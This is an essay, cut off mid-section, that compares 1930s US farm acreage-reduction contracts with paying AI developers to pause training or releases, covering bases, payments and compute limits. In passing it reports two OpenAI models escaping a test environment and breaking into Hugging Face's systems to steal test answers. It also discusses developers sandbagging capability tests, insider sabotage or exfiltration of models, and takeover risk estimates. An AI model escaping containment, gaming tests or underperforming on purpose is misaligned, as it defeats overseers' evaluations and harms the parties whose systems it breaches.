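# Paying AI developers to idle capacity: the farm acreage-reduction contract as a model for a compensated pause

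## How farmers were paid not to plant, and what an AI pause means

An acreage-reduction contract is a voluntary agreement in which the government pays a farmer to plant less of a given crop. The promised cut is a share of the farmer's base, which is a past level of production. The United States began offering these contracts nationally in 1933, during the Great Depression, when crop prices had collapsed and farmers were still growing almost as much as before. The Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA), part of the Department of Agriculture, signed up farmers, had their fields measured and paid those who had kept to the agreement. Congress rewrote the law several times over the next half century but repeatedly returned to this kind of contract.

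A compensated pause would apply that bargain to artificial intelligence. Someone, most likely a government, would pay an AI developer to withhold specified training runs or releases for a period. The idea of slowing AI down gained considerable support in 2026, including from people who run the leading companies, but as of early December nobody appears to have published a proposal for farm-style contracts with AI developers. The analysis that follows therefore draws on the farm record and research on AI computing, not on an existing plan.

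### The farm crisis of 1929 to 1933

American farming was in trouble well before the stock market crash. Bowers, Rasmussen and Baker (1984), in *History of Agricultural Price-Support and Adjustment Programs, 1933-84*, date the decline to the summer of 1920, when export volumes and prices began to fall after the First World War. For the rest of the decade, farmers received low prices for their products and paid high prices for what they bought. Conditions became desperate after 1929, and by 1932 the net income of farm operators was less than a third of its 1929 level.

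Oddly, farm output hardly changed during the collapse. *Economic Bases for the Agricultural Adjustment Act* (Ezekiel and Bean, 1933) compares February 1929 with February 1933. Both men were economic advisers in the farm administration and wrote to justify the new law, but their figures are ordinary official statistics. The prices farmers received had fallen by 64 percent and the prices they paid by 34 percent, but net agricultural production had fallen by 4.6 percent. Over the same four years, manufacturers cut their output by almost half and wholesale prices outside agriculture fell by only 28 percent, while farmers kept producing and took whatever price they could get.

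A single farmer had no better option. More than a million farms grew cotton, and none was large enough to affect the price. Suppose a farm sells 10,000 pounds a year at 6.5 cents a pound, the price of cotton in 1932, and that a 30 percent cut by every farm would raise the price to 10 cents. The farm's sales would then be as follows.

| | Other farms plant as before | Other farms cut by 30 percent |
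|---|---|---|
| This farm plants as before | $650 | $1,000 |
| This farm cuts by 30 percent | $455 | $700 |

If every farm cuts, each sells $700 worth of cotton instead of $650 and spends less on seed and picking. Yet whatever the others do, this farm takes in more by planting its whole field. It gives up $195 in sales if it cuts alone and $300 if everyone cuts. A payment that goes only to farmers who cut can make up for this, provided it exceeds the lost sales minus the costs saved. But the paymaster's task gets harder as the programme succeeds, because the price of cotton rises and a farmer gives up more by staying in.

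The group's gain also depends on how much the price rises. In the example, a 30 percent cut raises farmers' total revenue only if the price goes above about 9.3 cents. Ezekiel and Bean conceded that smaller crops do not raise incomes for every product, and they expected the law's effect to vary by commodity.

Farmers tried to cut production without the government. In the 1920s farm journals urged their readers to control production, and some districts attempted to hold crops off the market. Those efforts failed, as Bowers and colleagues recount, and the voluntary organisations of wheat and livestock producers that followed collapsed. Congress then passed the McNary-Haugen plan to sell the surplus abroad at world prices, but President Coolidge vetoed it twice, the second time in 1928. In 1929 Congress set up the Federal Farm Board with a revolving fund of $500 million. The board lent to cooperatives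 and tried to control surpluses by buying them, but it had no power over planting, and by mid-1932 its attempt to hold up prices had failed. That December its own members told Congress that somebody would have to regulate acreage, sales or both.

By then economists had worked out how this might be done with the farmers' consent. M. L. Wilson of Montana State College helped develop and promote the "voluntary domestic allotment plan", under which the government would tax crops when they were processed and share the money only among farmers who signed contracts to control production.

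### The powers in the 1933 Act

Congress adopted the plan as one of several instruments in the *Agricultural Adjustment Act*, which became law on May 12, 1933. The Act's stated aim was to restore the purchasing power that farm products had between August 1909 and July 1914, a goal later known as parity. Wheat averaged 88.4 cents a bushel in those base years. In June 1942, in an example from Bowers and colleagues, the things farmers bought cost 52 percent more, so parity for wheat was 88.4 cents times 1.52, or 134.4 cents. The market price was 95.7 cents, about 71 percent of parity.

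Section 8 gave the Secretary of Agriculture the central power behind the contracts. He could arrange cuts in acreage, or in production for market, "through agreements with producers or by other voluntary methods", and could make "rental or benefit payments" in return, in whatever amounts he thought fair and reasonable. The commodities originally eligible were wheat, cotton, field corn, hogs, rice, tobacco and milk.

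Most of the money was to come from a processing tax on the first domestic processor of the crop, which was the miller for wheat and the spinner for cotton. The tax began only when the Secretary announced payments for that crop. The rate was normally the difference between the current farm price and the parity price, but the Secretary had to set a lower one if he found that the full rate would reduce consumption enough to build up new surpluses. Congress added $100 million from the Treasury for administration and payments.

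The Secretary could also make marketing agreements with processors and producers' associations, and the Act exempted these agreements from the antitrust laws. He could license processors and distributors too, and revoke a licence if its holder broke the terms. So although farmers could choose whether to take part, the programme was much less voluntary for the firms that handled their cotton.

### A cotton contract from sign-up to payment

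The AAA started with cotton because cotton was in the worst position. Its price had dropped from 29 cents a pound in 1923 to 6.5 cents in 1932. The 1933 crop was already planted when the Act passed, so the AAA paid farmers to plough up about 10 million acres, a quarter of the crop. From 1934 the contracts applied before planting, which was cheaper for everybody and easier to defend while people were going hungry.

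A farmer signed up through the county extension agent and a committee of local growers. He signed an offer stating his acreage and how much of it he would give up. The offer bound the government only after the Secretary of Agriculture accepted it.

The base, from which a farmer's reduction was measured, was set in three ways. In the plough-up, it was the crop standing in the field that summer. Section 6 of the Act instead used the farmer's production in the preceding year. The 1934 contracts used an average over several earlier years, so one unusual season was less likely to distort the figure.

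Section 6 required farmers to promise a reduction of at least 30 percent from the year before. The 1934 contract limited a farmer's planting to between 55 and 65 percent of his base, and the government rented the rest. A farmer with a base of 40 acres could plant 22 to 26 acres and would rent out the other 14 to 18. The upper limit ensured a substantial cut, and the lower limit kept farmers from living on rent from the whole field.

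Section 6 set two more conditions. The farmer could not use more commercial fertiliser per acre on the land he kept in cotton, and he could not grow any other nationally produced crop for sale on the land he took out of cotton. Congress evidently expected farmers to try both. Either would have caused slippage, which is the gap between the share of capacity idled and the smaller share by which output falls.

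During the season, a local inspector measured the fields and compared the planted area with the contract. In the early years he did this on foot, but aerial photographs replaced much of this work later in the decade. For the plough-up, he also checked that the promised rows were gone. If the farm had complied, he certified it, and the certificate went through the county office to Washington. The farmer received full payment only after this certification.

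The government could pay the farmer in cash or with an option on cotton. The option, set out in section 6, tied his reward to the success of the whole programme. It gave him the right to buy as much cotton from the government's stock as he had agreed not to grow, at the average price the government had paid. He could exercise it until January 1, 1934, if he proved that he had complied. Suppose the farm in the earlier table gives up 3,000 pounds and the government's average price is 6 cents a pound. If cotton rises to 10 cents, the option is worth 4 cents a pound, or $120, before storage charges. That is less than half of the $300 in sales the farmer gives up when everyone else is also cutting production. If cotton stays below 6 cents, he lets the option lapse and owes nothing. In practice, the AAA offered either a cash payment or a smaller cash payment together with an option.

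The 1933 contracts lasted less than three years in their original form, but later programmes used the same method. After the Supreme Court struck down the Act in January 1936, Congress passed the Soil Conservation and Domestic Allotment Act, which paid farmers for conservation. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 combined acreage allotments with price-support loans and, for several crops, marketing quotas. The Soil Bank, which began in 1956, took land out of production for short and long terms. The payment-in-kind programme of 1983 added surplus commodities to the government's usual cash payments in return for very large cuts in grain, cotton and rice acreage. The Conservation Reserve, which Congress created in 1985, pays landowners an annual rent to keep fragile land out of crops for ten years or more.

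### What an AI developer could withhold

In the AI industry, the nearest thing to land is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run their models. Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. How capable a model becomes depends largely on the amount of computation that goes into it, along with the quality of the data and algorithms.

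A model is stored as a very large file of numbers. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers or improves them in an existing model. Chips process examples or practice tasks, score the model's output and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating this for weeks or months for the largest systems. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question or write software. Release means making the model available to people outside the company. A frontier developer, which builds the most capable models of its time, typically uses a new model internally before releasing it, and may never release it.

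These activities are harder to separate than cotton and fallow land. Many of the same chips can do both training and inference. Inference also contributes to development, because developers now use their own models to write code and run experiments. The AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that the company was merging into its codebase as of May. A developer that stopped all training runs could therefore still use existing models to prepare the next one, and a developer could also keep training while withholding a release. The proposals of 2026 differ on which of these counts as a pause.

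### The pause proposals of 2026

AI companies face a version of the cotton farmer's problem, with higher stakes for whoever moves first. A farmer who cut acreage alone lost a season's income but could plant again in the spring on the same terms, whereas a developer that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies would also benefit less directly from stopping together. Farmers collect the higher cotton price when they all cut, but much of the benefit of a pause by all developers is a lower risk of disaster, and most of that goes to people who own no part of an AI company.

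In their June post for Anthropic's in-house institute, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors and humans gradually lose track of the process. They wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and wrote that Anthropic expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. It would also need agreement in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges. They thought verification was the hardest part, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. They thought one company could pause immediately, but that this would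 mainly change who was in the lead.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at the start (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,376 by the time Deseret News (2026) wrote about it in August. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signers Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The letter came soon after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test.

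The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". Newspapers often described the letter as a call to slow down, but it did not ask any company to change its speed at that moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, calls it a request to prepare mechanisms for later coordination in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The breadth of the signatures is good evidence of alarm inside the companies, but much weaker evidence that the companies would accept any particular limit.

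The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published the most detailed domestic designs in August in *How to pace the US frontier*. It proposed four, which it called tentative, and assumed the federal government would enforce them.

- The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. One way to enforce it is to require developers to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Any chips without customers would have to stand idle.
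- A looser rule would reserve a minimum share of compute for outside customers, say 70 percent, and another share, say 25 percent, for safety research that the company must publish. Some 5 percent would then remain for making models more capable.
- A waiting period would keep new models out of AI research. Companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
- A cap on risk would require each company to stay below a level of danger that outside assessors estimate. The group regards this as the best regime if regulators can run it competently, and also as the one most exposed to pressure and political abuse.

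Section 6 of the cotton contract barred the farmer from growing another crop for sale on the land he took out of cotton. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants companies to keep selling outside customers the use of their existing models, so that they still earn money during a pause. A developer under such a rule would lose the future value of a better model but keep much of its present income, so compensation, if anyone offered it, would have to cover only what the developer lost.

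In September, two documents called on the companies to act without waiting for a law. A statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted early in the month urged frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement at once, with independent third parties to verify it, alongside government action. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access inside each frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Congress had removed one such difficulty for farm products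 in 1933 by exempting marketing agreements from antitrust law.

Altman and Elon Musk reacted favourably to the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected that the man proposing to set the pace ran the company that was winning the race. The objection would apply equally to a paid pause that tied each developer's payment to its current size, as farm payments were tied to a farm's base.

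By November Amodei wanted binding legislation, although in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first and because he believes AI can be built safely. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises his proposals: a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or puts one to internal use, mandatory outside testing with a government power to block training as well as releases, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. The speed limit might be a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law,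 while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself.

The AI Futures Project replied the next day that this was too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If China was determined to race anyway, American development should resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a purely domestic measure cannot be enough.

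All of these proposals rely on rules or agreements, and none would pay developers to idle capacity. A rule is enforced by law and leaves developers to bear the cost of compliance, while under an agreement each developer benefits from the restraint of the others. A paid pause would be voluntary, so the payment would have to be attractive to developers, and any who declined it could carry on. The AI Futures Project's August post comes closest to this idea. Its classification of possible designs lists "Taxing/subsidizing" as a way to influence developers and idle compute as something a measure could target, but the group does not recommend a subsidy or describe how one would work.

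One developer has already delayed a training run without being paid to. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its makers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If a government had been paying for pauses that autumn, it could easily have paid Anthropic for a delay it was going to make anyway. Such a payment would have lacked what economists call additionality, the part of a cut that would not have happened without the payment.

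## What a contract would buy: idle chips, withheld training or withheld releases

A cotton contract paid farmers to leave acres unplanted, so those acres produced no cotton. Someone paying for an AI pause could choose among four commitments from a developer: to switch off some of its chips, to use those chips only to serve customers and never to train, to not start a particular training run it had planned, or to finish a model and not release it.

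A limit on chips is an input control, like a limit on acres, because it restricts what goes into production. Withholding a release is an output control, like a limit on how many pounds of a crop a farmer may sell. An agreement to withhold a named training run is a mix of the two, because it rules out one use of the inputs to prevent one product.

### What each purchase stops

Switching chips off stops all the work they would have done, including training, experiments and customer service, but the developer still decides what to run on its other chips. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A company with that split could idle a quarter of its chips, turn away most of its customers and train as much as before. It would lose a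 lot of revenue, but the payment for idle chips would make up some of the loss. It could also rent replacement chips, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A contract would therefore have to cover rented chips as well as a developer's own.

Barring chips from training but letting them serve customers should cost the payer less than idling them, because the developer keeps earning. The covered chips can no longer produce or improve a model. But people can still use existing models, including to do harm, and the developer has more capacity to run them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, links job losses to how intensively businesses use powerful AI. If that is right, moving chips from research to serving customers could speed up job losses even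 as it delays new models. The contract would also have to limit the chips to outside customers, because inference for a developer's own staff is partly research.

A promise not to start a named training run delays one model, but most of the developer's research could continue. felipecalerof puts the run that produces a finished model at about 10 percent of the compute a company uses for research and development, but warns that the figure rests mainly on one estimate for one laboratory in one year. Epoch AI also found that final runs took a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The developer could use the chips set aside for the cancelled run for more research, or change the plan slightly and call it a different run.

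A general size limit avoids the need to name individual training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing AI services would continue. The limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms keep making it possible to train more capable models below the limit.

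Withholding a release keeps a model away from outsiders. In April Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a model that could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in software and write the code to exploit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Withholding such a model keeps it from criminals and gives software makers time to repair their products. It also stops rivals from training their own models on its answers.

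The time may be short, however. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI released the model on September 3. A contract would also need to define release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected customers, and the parties would have to agree in advance whether that counted as a release.

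None of this addresses the risks inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes three: a model or an employee could sabotage AI research, insiders could misuse the model for something like a large cyberattack, and the model or an employee could copy the model out of the company's control. Staff sometimes have versions without the safety filters in the public version. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic said its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were also unreleased, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

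Internal use also shapes later models, so *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls it upstream of public release. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. When Mills asked about such concerns, an Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Acres, pounds and clover

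The farm programmes tried both input and output controls. The main cotton contracts limited acres, although the price depended on how many pounds were produced. For most types of tobacco, Bowers and colleagues explain, the AAA also gave each farmer under contract an allotment, which was the quantity he could produce for sale. A tobacco grower who raised his yield per acre therefore gained nothing once he had reached his allotment. In 1934 Congress moved towards output control for cotton too, by heavily taxing cotton ginned above a farm's quota.

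The 1936 conservation program paid farmers to move land from soil-depleting crops, which included the surplus ones, to soil-conserving legumes and grasses, but it set no limit on the acres or pounds of any crop. The acreage planted to the basic crops rose that year. A severe drought cut the harvest and hid the failure until 1937, when normal weather returned and so did the surpluses. A payment for clover reduces the cotton crop only if the clover goes on land that would otherwise have grown cotton. A subsidy for AI safety research would have the same weakness if developers bought extra chips for it and didn't cut back their other work.

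Tobacco is easy to measure because anyone with a scale can weigh it. The corresponding output of a training run is capability, and tests of capability can disagree badly. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. On a general capability index it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. The buyer of a capability limit would therefore get very different results depending on which test the contract used.

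The tests are also becoming less informative. Anthropic conceded that its most concrete ones "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer under a capability limit would also have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. For now, though, chips are much easier to count than capability is to measure, which is a good reason to start with inputs even though they are less closely tied to the harm.

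### How the compute floors would work

The AI Futures Project's compute floors are an unusual kind of input control. They set minimum shares of compute for permitted uses. In the group's example, at least 70 percent goes to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

Customer work could still contribute to research unless the rules prevented it. A company might sell computing time to an outside firm, which would run the company's models on practice tasks, grade the results and send them back as training data. The company might also train on its records of what customers did. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything they keep from serving customers, with outside auditors checking that they comply.

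The safety share raises a different problem, because much research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far more than its regulator about which it is doing. The group would enforce publication rather than try to police the research's purpose. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay for all of the work and have to share the findings with its competitors. But companies may keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to the models that use those methods. The group would begin at about 5 percent, small enough to tolerate even if companies spent it all on capability, and raise the share once the rules seemed to be working. Its forecasts still assume some leakage, treating the 25 percent for safety as if it contributed as much to capability as another 5 percent spent directly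 on capability.

The change would be large for a company like Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so roughly 40 percent went on running models. The share spent on serving customers was even lower in the first half of 2026. If the floors had applied to that half-year's $8.9 billion bill, the allowance for capability work would have been about $450 million. Anthropic spent around $6 billion or more on everything other than serving customers, including some safety research.

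Because the allowance is a percentage, it grows with the company's compute spending. Anthropic's is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). If that continued, 5 percent of the total would equal 20 percent of today's spending after one year and 80 percent after two, which is more than the company now devotes to all its research. Growth would probably slow under such a rule, since much of the spending is a bet on better models. Still, a payer should fix the allowance as an absolute amount or tighten the percentage as the total rises. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares based on how fast measured capability was improving.

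At a customer floor of 100 percent the allowance disappears. The rule then forbids the company to train a new model, improve an old one or run its models for its own researchers, so a rule about serving customers amounts to a pause in frontier development. The AI Futures Project admits two main weaknesses. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the rule took effect and save it for later. Its engineers could also keep finding more efficient ways to run models, because people can do that work without the company's AI. The group thinks that keeping a share for safety research during a full pause would be desirable, but that it would bring back the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work.

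### Three developers who might be paid for very little

A contract should measure idled capacity by computing power rather than by number of chips, because a developer could otherwise meet its quota by switching off its oldest ones. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, half old and half new, and each new chip is three times as fast as an old one. If it agrees to switch off 30 percent of its chips and picks 30,000 old ones, it idles only 15 percent of its computing capacity. The example is realistic because most of the world's AI computing capacity is new. Total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, by Epoch AI's figures, so chips more than a year old can account for at most 38 percent of it. The same problem arises when a contract bars a share of chips from training, because the developer can serve its customers with the old chips and train on the new ones.

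Another developer trains a hundred small models, each with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Each run is below the limit at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training, although it would still need approval. Together the runs use ninety times that limit. A contract against a named run would not affect this developer. It is uncertain how much this matters. A hundred small models are not equivalent to one large one, and some methods work only at scale. For example, felipecalerof points out that step-by-step reasoning would not have worked in a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. But developers use small experiments to find better algorithms, which make the next large run cheaper.

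The remedy in that post is a yearly cap on each company's total research compute, with a limit on single runs as a backstop. A company might evade the cap by labelling research as inference or by splitting itself into several firms. The backstop is there because one very large training run would be harder to disguise. Barring chips from all training would also prevent the training of the hundred small models, provided the contract covered the chips used for them.

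Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. A government that paid the company not to release Model 2 would have bought nothing, while Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily for coding, agentic work (longer tasks that a model carries out largely by itself) and data generation. A ban on training would have prevented this use only if it had begun before the model was finished. After that, the payer would have to buy limits on internal use. A floor on work for outside customers limits internal use indirectly, because work for the company's own staff does not count towards it.

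### A lower total or a single breach

Cotton farmers wanted a higher price, and the price depended on the size of the whole crop. If every cotton farm signed a contract to cut production by 30 percent, and 2 percent of these equal-sized farms secretly planted everything, the crop would fall by 29.4 percent instead of 30. That would hardly change the price, so the AAA could tolerate missing some fields.

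A pause in AI may not have this tolerance. If a government buys out fifty training runs and one goes ahead in secret, that run may produce the model the government feared, even though 98 percent of the contracts held. A farmer who cheats harvests only one field, while a developer that cheats can copy the finished model onto as many chips as it can get. The AI Futures Project wants risk assessed in advance for a related reason, since later evaluation is no help "when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable".

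The contrast holds if one sufficiently capable model can do decisive harm, for example by escaping human control or by giving someone the means for a catastrophic attack. Other dangers from AI grow more gradually. felipecalerof proposes hard caps on activities whose harm jumps suddenly at some level and taxes on those whose harm rises smoothly, and puts unemployment in the second group. For harms in that group, one extra training run does only a little damage, so a contract that most developers keep delivers most of the benefit, as it did with cotton.

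Some of the worry inside AI companies is about speed more than any one model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The AI Futures Project treats risk as partly building up over time. In its purely illustrative example, going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation lowers this to 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. If risk accumulates like that, slowing one company has some value even when the others carry on, as long as somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer.

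But a secret run could do serious damage on this account too, because a model that was good at AI research would speed up everything the developer did afterwards. The payer also cannot know beforehand which run will matter. Model 2 was a modest advance on Mythos 5, but the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was much larger. Even felipecalerof, who generally prefers gradual limits, accepts that a full pause could be right if harm is very sudden or comes without good warning. A government that fears a single model should therefore buy out all training above some size, and should not expect 98 percent compliance to give it 98 percent of the safety. One mainly worried about speed would get more from limiting total research compute, where it could tolerate some cheating.

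## The base and the payment

A government that buys any of these limits has to estimate what the developer would have done without a contract and price the difference. Farm officials had the same problem with every field. They measured each cut from a base and paid a standard rate, and often spent far more than idling the land required.

### How a farm got its base

The AAA used different base years for different crops. Its 1934 cotton contracts measured the cut from a farm's cotton acreage in 1928 to 1932, and its wheat contracts used average production over the same five years. Its corn contracts used average acreage in 1932 and 1933. According to Bowers and colleagues, sugar growers could choose either their average acreage over the preceding two, three, four or five years, or 70 percent of their production in 1933 or 1934. A grower would naturally pick the largest.

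A large base helps a farmer twice, because it raises both his payment and the acreage he may still plant. Under the wheat contract, the government paid about 30 cents a bushel on 54 percent of the farm's base output, which stood for the part of the crop that Americans consumed at home. In return, the farmer cut his wheat acreage by 15 percent in 1934. A farm with a base of 100 acres, yielding 12 bushels an acre, would have received:

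100 acres × 12 bushels × 0.54 × $0.30 = $194.40

The government paid the farm $12.96 for each of the 15 acres it idled. Those acres would have grown 180 bushels, so the payment came to $1.08 for every bushel not grown. This was generous, because even at 88.4 cents a bushel, the average price in the good years before the First World War, the crop would have sold for only $159, and the farmer would have had to pay for seed and harvesting.

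The terms improved for the farmer in 1935, when the required cut fell to 10 percent and the same payment rate came to $19.44 per idle acre. The government also paid for the 1933 crop, for which the contract required no cut. Over the three years, the farm would have collected $583.20 for idling 15 acres in one year and 10 in another, or about $23 per idle acre. Officials openly promoted the wheat programme as a way to raise farm income, and droughts had already reduced the surplus.

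Suppose the farmer persuades his county committee that he used to plant 120 acres when he really planted 100. His payment rises to $233.28. His limit becomes 85 percent of 120 acres, or 102, so he can still plant all 100 acres and comply.

The contract in that case has no additionality, because the payment does not cause any cut. Additionality can also be low when the base is honest. If the farmer had meant to plant only 90 acres in 1934, perhaps because he was short of seed, the contract would have taken just 5 more acres out of wheat, at a cost to the government of $38.88 each. Nobody can observe what a farmer would have planted without the contract, and past acreage is only a stand-in for it.

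Later laws made the base harder to inflate. Under the 1981 farm act, officials calculated a farm's payment from the acres it planted that year, multiplied by a factor of 80 to 100 percent, and a farmer could substitute his actual yield if it was higher than the official one. Planting more therefore raised the payment immediately. Herlihy, Haley and Johnston (1992), in *Assessing Model Assumptions in Trade Liberalization Modeling*, explain how the 1985 act weakened this link. The base became the average acreage of the preceding five years, and it could not exceed the average of the last two. A farmer who went from 100 acres to 110 added only 2 acres to his next base. Idled land counted as planted, so keeping to the contract didn't shrink a farmer's base. But a moving average only delays the reward for expanding, because a farmer who stays at 110 acres for five years ends up with a base of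 110.

In 1996 Congress tried to stop farmers from planting more to raise their bases by fixing the bases at their 1991 to 1995 averages. Farmers could do little to prepare, because most crops were already planted when the proposal first circulated in June 1995. But in 2002 Congress let them update their bases using their 1998 to 2001 plantings. Khandelwal (2005), in *Are U.S. Agricultural Subsidies Amber or Green?*, used a federal farm survey to test whether farmers had expected the update. He estimated that in 2001 they gave it a 42 percent chance, and that this expectation changed cotton and rice acreage by only 1.4 to 2.3 percent, compared with 3.5 to 5.8 percent if they had been certain. The effect was modest, but the 2002 update gave farmers a reason to expect another.

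### What the 1972 payments bought

Even with an accurate base, a standard rate overpays most of the people who accept it. The rate has to be high enough to attract the last farmer the government wants to enroll, and everyone who would have accepted less gets the same rate.

In 1972 the U.S. government paid $3,531 million to growers of feed grain, wheat and cotton who set land aside. In the USDA Economic Research Service's *Estimating the Income Supplement in Farm Program Payments* (1974), the agricultural economist Thomas Miller estimated that about 46 percent of this money supplemented the growers' incomes and was not needed to get them to idle the land. The share was 25 percent for feed grains, 48 percent for wheat and 92 percent for cotton.

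Miller assumed that a farmer would idle an acre if the payment exceeded what he expected to earn on it after variable costs such as seed and fuel. He used crop budgets to estimate how those returns varied among farms in each of seven regions. This gave him a curve showing how many acres farmers would idle at each payment rate. He took the programme's minimum cost to be what the government would have spent if it had paid each farmer only the lowest amount that farmer would accept, and he classed everything above that as income supplement.

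We can roughly check Miller's results without the curve. In the Great Plains, nearly all the eligible wheat land was in the programme, so the average minimum price should be close to the average expected return, which was 74 cents a bushel. The government paid $1.34 a bushel on the whole allotment but required farmers to idle an area equal to only 83 percent of it, so it paid $1.61 for each bushel's worth of idle land. The 74 cents needed is 46 percent of that, which leaves a surplus of 54 percent, close to Miller's estimate of 53 percent. For cotton in the South Central region, the government paid 15 cents a pound on the whole allotment for idling a fifth of it, or 75 cents for each pound not grown. The expected return was about 6 cents, which leaves a surplus of 92 percent, the same as Miller's estimate.

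The check also shows that the surplus depends heavily on the expected return, which Miller took from budgets for 1970 and an estimate of the prices farmers expected. If Great Plains farmers had expected to clear a dollar a bushel on their wheat, the surplus would have been about 38 percent.

Most of the biases Miller admits would make his 46 percent estimate too low. Many farmers set aside their poorer land or a less valuable crop, so they gave up less than he assumed. Some would have joined for little or no payment, because joining also made them eligible for government loans on their whole crop. But cotton growers had to keep planting some cotton to qualify, and perhaps 1 or 2 percent of what he counted as surplus compensated them for that. A more serious objection is that he measures surplus against each farmer's lowest price, which no agency knows. Miller himself doubted that anyone could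 run a voluntary programme with no surplus. The government might have saved some of the $1.6 billion, though not all of it, by taking bids, or by paying less per acre and letting farmers idle more. Where the 1972 programme did offer a lower rate for extra idle land, only 21 percent of the payment was surplus, compared with 51 percent for the land farmers had to idle to qualify.

### A base for a company that doubles every six months

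A farm's past production predicts its future production tolerably well, because it rarely quadruples in a year. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was quadrupling every year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes the same rate for a laboratory's compute, which it has doubling every six months.

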